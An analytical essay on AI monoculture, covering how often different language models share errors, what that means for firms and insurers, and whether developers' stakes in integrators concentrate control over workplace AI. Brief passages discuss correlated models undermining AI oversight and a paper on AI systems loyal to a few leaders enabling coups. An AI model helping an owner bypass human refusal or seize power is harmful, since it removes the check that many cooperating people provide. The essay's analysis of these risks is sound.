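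Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

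Studies of professional work found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult patient cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture. Overall, though, pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, not far above the 66.8% expected if their failures had been unrelated.

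A simple formula converts this overlap into a number of independent opinions. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ* (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine leading models, which makes the nine worth about 2.2.

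For a customer, the more useful comparison is between models from one developer and models from several. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a smaller gap, with 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. They also measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, reading each verdict from the models' internal activity. Depending on the method, choosing models from different families lowered this rate from 9.8% to 8.9% or raised it from 8.4% to 8.9%.

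Choosing the mix of models carefully gives better results. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that majority votes in groups of five models chosen to produce text in different ways gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes in equally capable groups. The general pattern also has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Google's Gemini over 62 tasks, while the errors of a group of other models were strongly correlated (0.90).

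Some of the measured overlap in errors may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than similarity between the models. Suppose half of all questions are hard, and two models answer every easy question correctly but each have an independent 50% chance of getting a hard one right. Each model is wrong on 25% of questions, so a calculation that ignores difficulty would predict that both are wrong on 6.25%. Both are in fact wrong on 12.5%, because all their errors fall on the hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) finds that adjusting for difficulty removes most of the apparent monoculture and makes the correlation slightly negative for some pairs of models. It also notes that this adjustment can hide a real monoculture, because a blind spot shared by all the models makes a question look hard.

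If every model miscodes the same clinic visits, a second model won't catch the errors, whether the models are too alike or the notes are difficult. People may provide a more independent check. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts from three developers' older models on 568 questions and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. An owner that steers clinics to its own model may therefore do less harm than one that persuades them to stop having people check the bills.

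### Two thousand firms

Suppose 2,000 firms use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. On average, 20 firms will have one each year, but the number will vary more from year to year if firms tend to fail together than if they fail independently.

| How the firms fail | Average failures per year | Chance of a year with no failures | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | Less than 1 in 500 million | About 30 firms fail |
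| In five groups of 400 | 20 | 95% | 400 firms fail |
| All together | 20 | 99% | All 2,000 fail |

In the last row, the firms have a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure. Their managers could reasonably conclude that the system is very safe and cut the staff who would be needed if it stopped.

A failure at all 2,000 firms can do more than 100 times the damage of a failure at 20. An insurer with enough money for 100 claims a year could pay every claim in the first row, but only one in 20 if all the firms fail together. A clinic whose billing system breaks down can usually borrow coders from another clinic, unless that clinic has the same problem.

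Shared failures can also be quicker to repair. If each independent failure takes eight weeks to find and fix, 20 failures a year cause 160 weeks of trouble. If engineers can find and fix a shared failure in one week because 2,000 firms complain at once, it causes 2,000 weeks of trouble once a century, or an average of 20 a year. The firms would then have less trouble in total, but they would all have it at the same time.

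Real firms fall somewhere between the extremes. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of failures varies from year to year, is

√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 1,999*ρ*)).

The variation in yearly breakdowns is about 4 if the failures are independent and 199 if they are fully shared. With the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between model families, it would be about 100. Their correlation is for judgments of single claims, not yearly breakdowns, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that a mix of developers would halve the variation from its fully shared level but leave it far above the level for independent failures.

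These figures don't depend on who owns the integrators. A fault in Claude can affect everyone who uses it, including companies in which Anthropic has no stake. Ownership matters more for faults in the settings around the model, such as the 90% rule for sending bills, because an integrator may choose the same setting for all its customers.

### The argument that stakes concentrate control

The argument has four premises.

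1. A developer that owns part of an integrator steers the integrator's customers to its own model.
2. The owner sets common practices for those customers.
3. Customers find it more expensive to switch the longer they use a system.
4. The integrators that developers own serve a large part of the economy.
5. Therefore, a few owners come to decide how AI behaves in many workplaces.

Ode's Claude-first policy supports the first premise. But developers' market shares have changed a lot for reasons that have little to do with integrators. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Ode opened only in July 2026 and has several dozen customers, so it can't explain much of these changes. Menlo Ventures attributes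 the spending pattern to the models' abilities.

This market is highly concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The total here is more than 4,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Nearly all of this concentration would exist even if no developer had ever bought an integrator.

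The exact shares of spending are uncertain, and the investors who publish them have stakes in the companies they compare. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* put OpenAI far ahead, with about 56% of spending. Its survey is about a year older than Menlo's and covered only 100 executives at very large companies, which may explain the difference without any bias.

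Payment records are more neutral. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses spending data from customers of Ramp, an American business payment card company. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) therefore paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI. The data leave out free tools and AI built into other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

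Among very large companies, 81% use three or more families of models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, which draws on the a16z survey. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found in June 2026 that most of its large customers used more than one AI platform.

These figures are decent evidence that few businesses depend on one developer for everything, but weaker evidence about any particular job. A clinic network that used ChatGPT for emails and Claude for billing would count as a customer of two developers, but ChatGPT wouldn't be checking Claude's billing codes for errors. To test the first premise properly, researchers would need to know how many models a business has ready for the same task, and whether customers of Ode have fewer than similar customers of an independent integrator.

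### Common practices

The evidence for the second premise consists mostly of plans. Anthropic hopes to reuse templates, and OpenAI expects its venture to "generalize the most effective solution patterns". Reuse can be harmless, as when 200 clinic networks use the same code to connect a model to their records but each still decides who checks the bills. But if the shared code also comes with a 90% threshold that nobody thinks to change, whoever wrote it has set the threshold for all 200. Neither venture has published how many of its customers keep the default settings.

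Developers can also change how a model behaves for everyone who uses it without owning a stake in the businesses that deploy it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with chains of exceptions, such as rules for benefit eligibility. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April, although the model's name stayed the same and Anthropic had announced no new version. Customers had no say in this change, and they would have had none if accuracy had fallen.

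An integrator owned by an AI developer can also set permissions and human checks. The second premise is therefore plausible where customers lack their own engineers and the developer has enough votes to direct the integrator, as OpenAI does at the Deployment Company.

### Is switching getting harder?

Google's fall from 21% to 9% does not necessarily refute the third premise, that customers get locked in, because its existing customers may not have left. Menlo Ventures estimates that total business spending on AI use grew 5.4-fold in a year. If spending on direct access to models grew at the same rate, Google's sales more than doubled while its share fell by more than half. New customers and projects went to other developers, while old projects may have stayed where they were. eWeek reports that switching costs have grown over time for the earliest uses, such as customer support and searching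 a company's own documents.

A customer can stop depending on a developer by switching to an open-weight model, but that model will be months behind the best closed ones. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different measure and estimates the lag at about 4.4 months. Few clinics would notice the lag when coding medical bills, because a model that was good enough for that work in August is still good enough in December.

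Many businesses already use open models. Menlo Ventures estimates that they account for 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

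Open-weight models protect a customer less from its integrator than from the model's developer. A clinic network can replace the model and still depend on the integrator that connected it to the patient records and chose the settings. Open models can also produce a monoculture if thousands of businesses download the same one. The developer could not withdraw or change their copies without their consent, so it also could not repair a flaw in all of them.

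### How much of the economy is involved?

The fourth premise is currently the weakest. The partners in OpenAI's venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, about one for every 500 businesses that have adopted OpenAI's products.

Counting businesses could understate the ventures' reach, because a few customers do most of the spending. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If OpenAI's million customers follow that pattern, the top 10,000 account for 80% of its revenue. If all 2,000 sponsored businesses were typical members of that group, they would account for 16%. The real share is probably far lower, because the top 1% consists largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, while private equity firms usually buy established mid-sized companies.

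Most of the 2,000 also haven't hired the Deployment Company, and it couldn't serve them all soon. If it has 400 engineers and each customer needs four of them for six months, it can serve 200 businesses a year, so serving all 2,000 would take a decade. Reusable templates and buying more integrators would speed this up. OpenAI's consulting partners work with many thousands of other businesses, but OpenAI doesn't control those partners.

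Developers already have far more direct control over how AI behaves through products they built themselves than through ownership stakes. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses now spend $24 billion on the AI developers' own coding agents, up from $1 billion a year earlier, and $10 billion on other companies' coding tools. When a company uses Claude Code or Codex, the developer supplies both the model and the software around it, including the default permissions. These products probably matter more than Ode to the concern that a few developers will decide how AI behaves at work.

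The argument is therefore a reasonable warning about what could happen if the ventures grew a great deal, but a poor description of the economy in 2026. It does already fit some individual customers. For example, a small clinic network that gets its model, settings and repairs from an integrator owned by the model's developer has handed over most of its control over how the AI behaves, even if few other businesses have done the same.

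### The case for one responsible owner

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the common objections to monoculture, mainly for hiring, and find most of them weak. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that made monoculture look dangerous. Discrimination may be easier to find and remove with a single algorithm, because everyone can trace the outcome to one ranking, whereas it may be hard to tell which of many interacting algorithms caused a pattern.

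If one integrator chose a billing rule for 200 clinic networks and the rule overcharges, a complaint from one network can lead to a correction at all of them the same day. If the networks had each chosen the rule separately, each would have to discover the overcharging for itself.

However, an owner can spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. It can limit this danger by testing each change on a few customers first. If it has 2,000 customers and tests a bad update on 1% of them for a week, the update harms 20 firms instead of 2,000, provided that the fault shows up within the week. A fault such as a 3% error in billing codes might take longer to notice.

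The best-known objection to monoculture is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, however many algorithms the employers use. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants independently at random. But when the firms also had to fill a fixed number of jobs, the people hired tended to get jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

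This defence works for jobs, because their number is fixed, but not for medical scans that need an insurer's approval. Insurers have no set number of approvals, so if they all adopt a model that wrongly rejects scans for back pain, more patients go without them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people when every firm applies the same fixed cut-off. The case for one responsible owner is therefore stronger for repairing faults than for deciding who gets a loan, a treatment or an insurance payment.

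### Power over many workplaces

Other writers worry more about power than about errors. Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending in a whole sector. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares today's AI developers to the company that once "tried to own the front door to the web", and proposes open models as the remedy. Both proposals address who supplies the model, so neither would stop one integrator from setting the same rules for thousands of customers who use different models.

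In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who seizes power has always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse orders, and that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could remove this need. They are writing about governments and armies, and about AI more capable than people, so their concern is very different from a business using AI in its billing system.

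Still, workers' ability to refuse matters in ordinary businesses too. Suppose the owner of an integrator wants clinics to charge for the more expensive treatment whenever a doctor's notes are ambiguous. If people code the bills, the owner needs hundreds of coders to go along, and some will object or tell an insurer. If a model codes them, the owner only needs one engineer to change an instruction.

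There are other safeguards. The engineer can refuse, the change leaves a written record, and the developer may have trained the model to decline fraudulent requests. An independent developer could also enforce its ban on fraud if the integrator broke it, but a developer that owns most of the integrator would have to enforce the ban against its own business.

Grok is the clearest case of one owner controlling both a model and the platform where people use it. Only 6.3% of the businesses in Kharazian's data paid Grok's developer in October 2026, but Grok's owner decides what it may do on X for all of the platform's users. A developer with a small share of the business market can therefore still have considerable control over how AI behaves.

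Customers can keep some of this power with little effort. A clinic network's contract could require the network's own manager to approve any change to the billing instructions or the human checks, and let the network keep a copy of both. If the network later left its integrator, it would at least know which rules it had been following.
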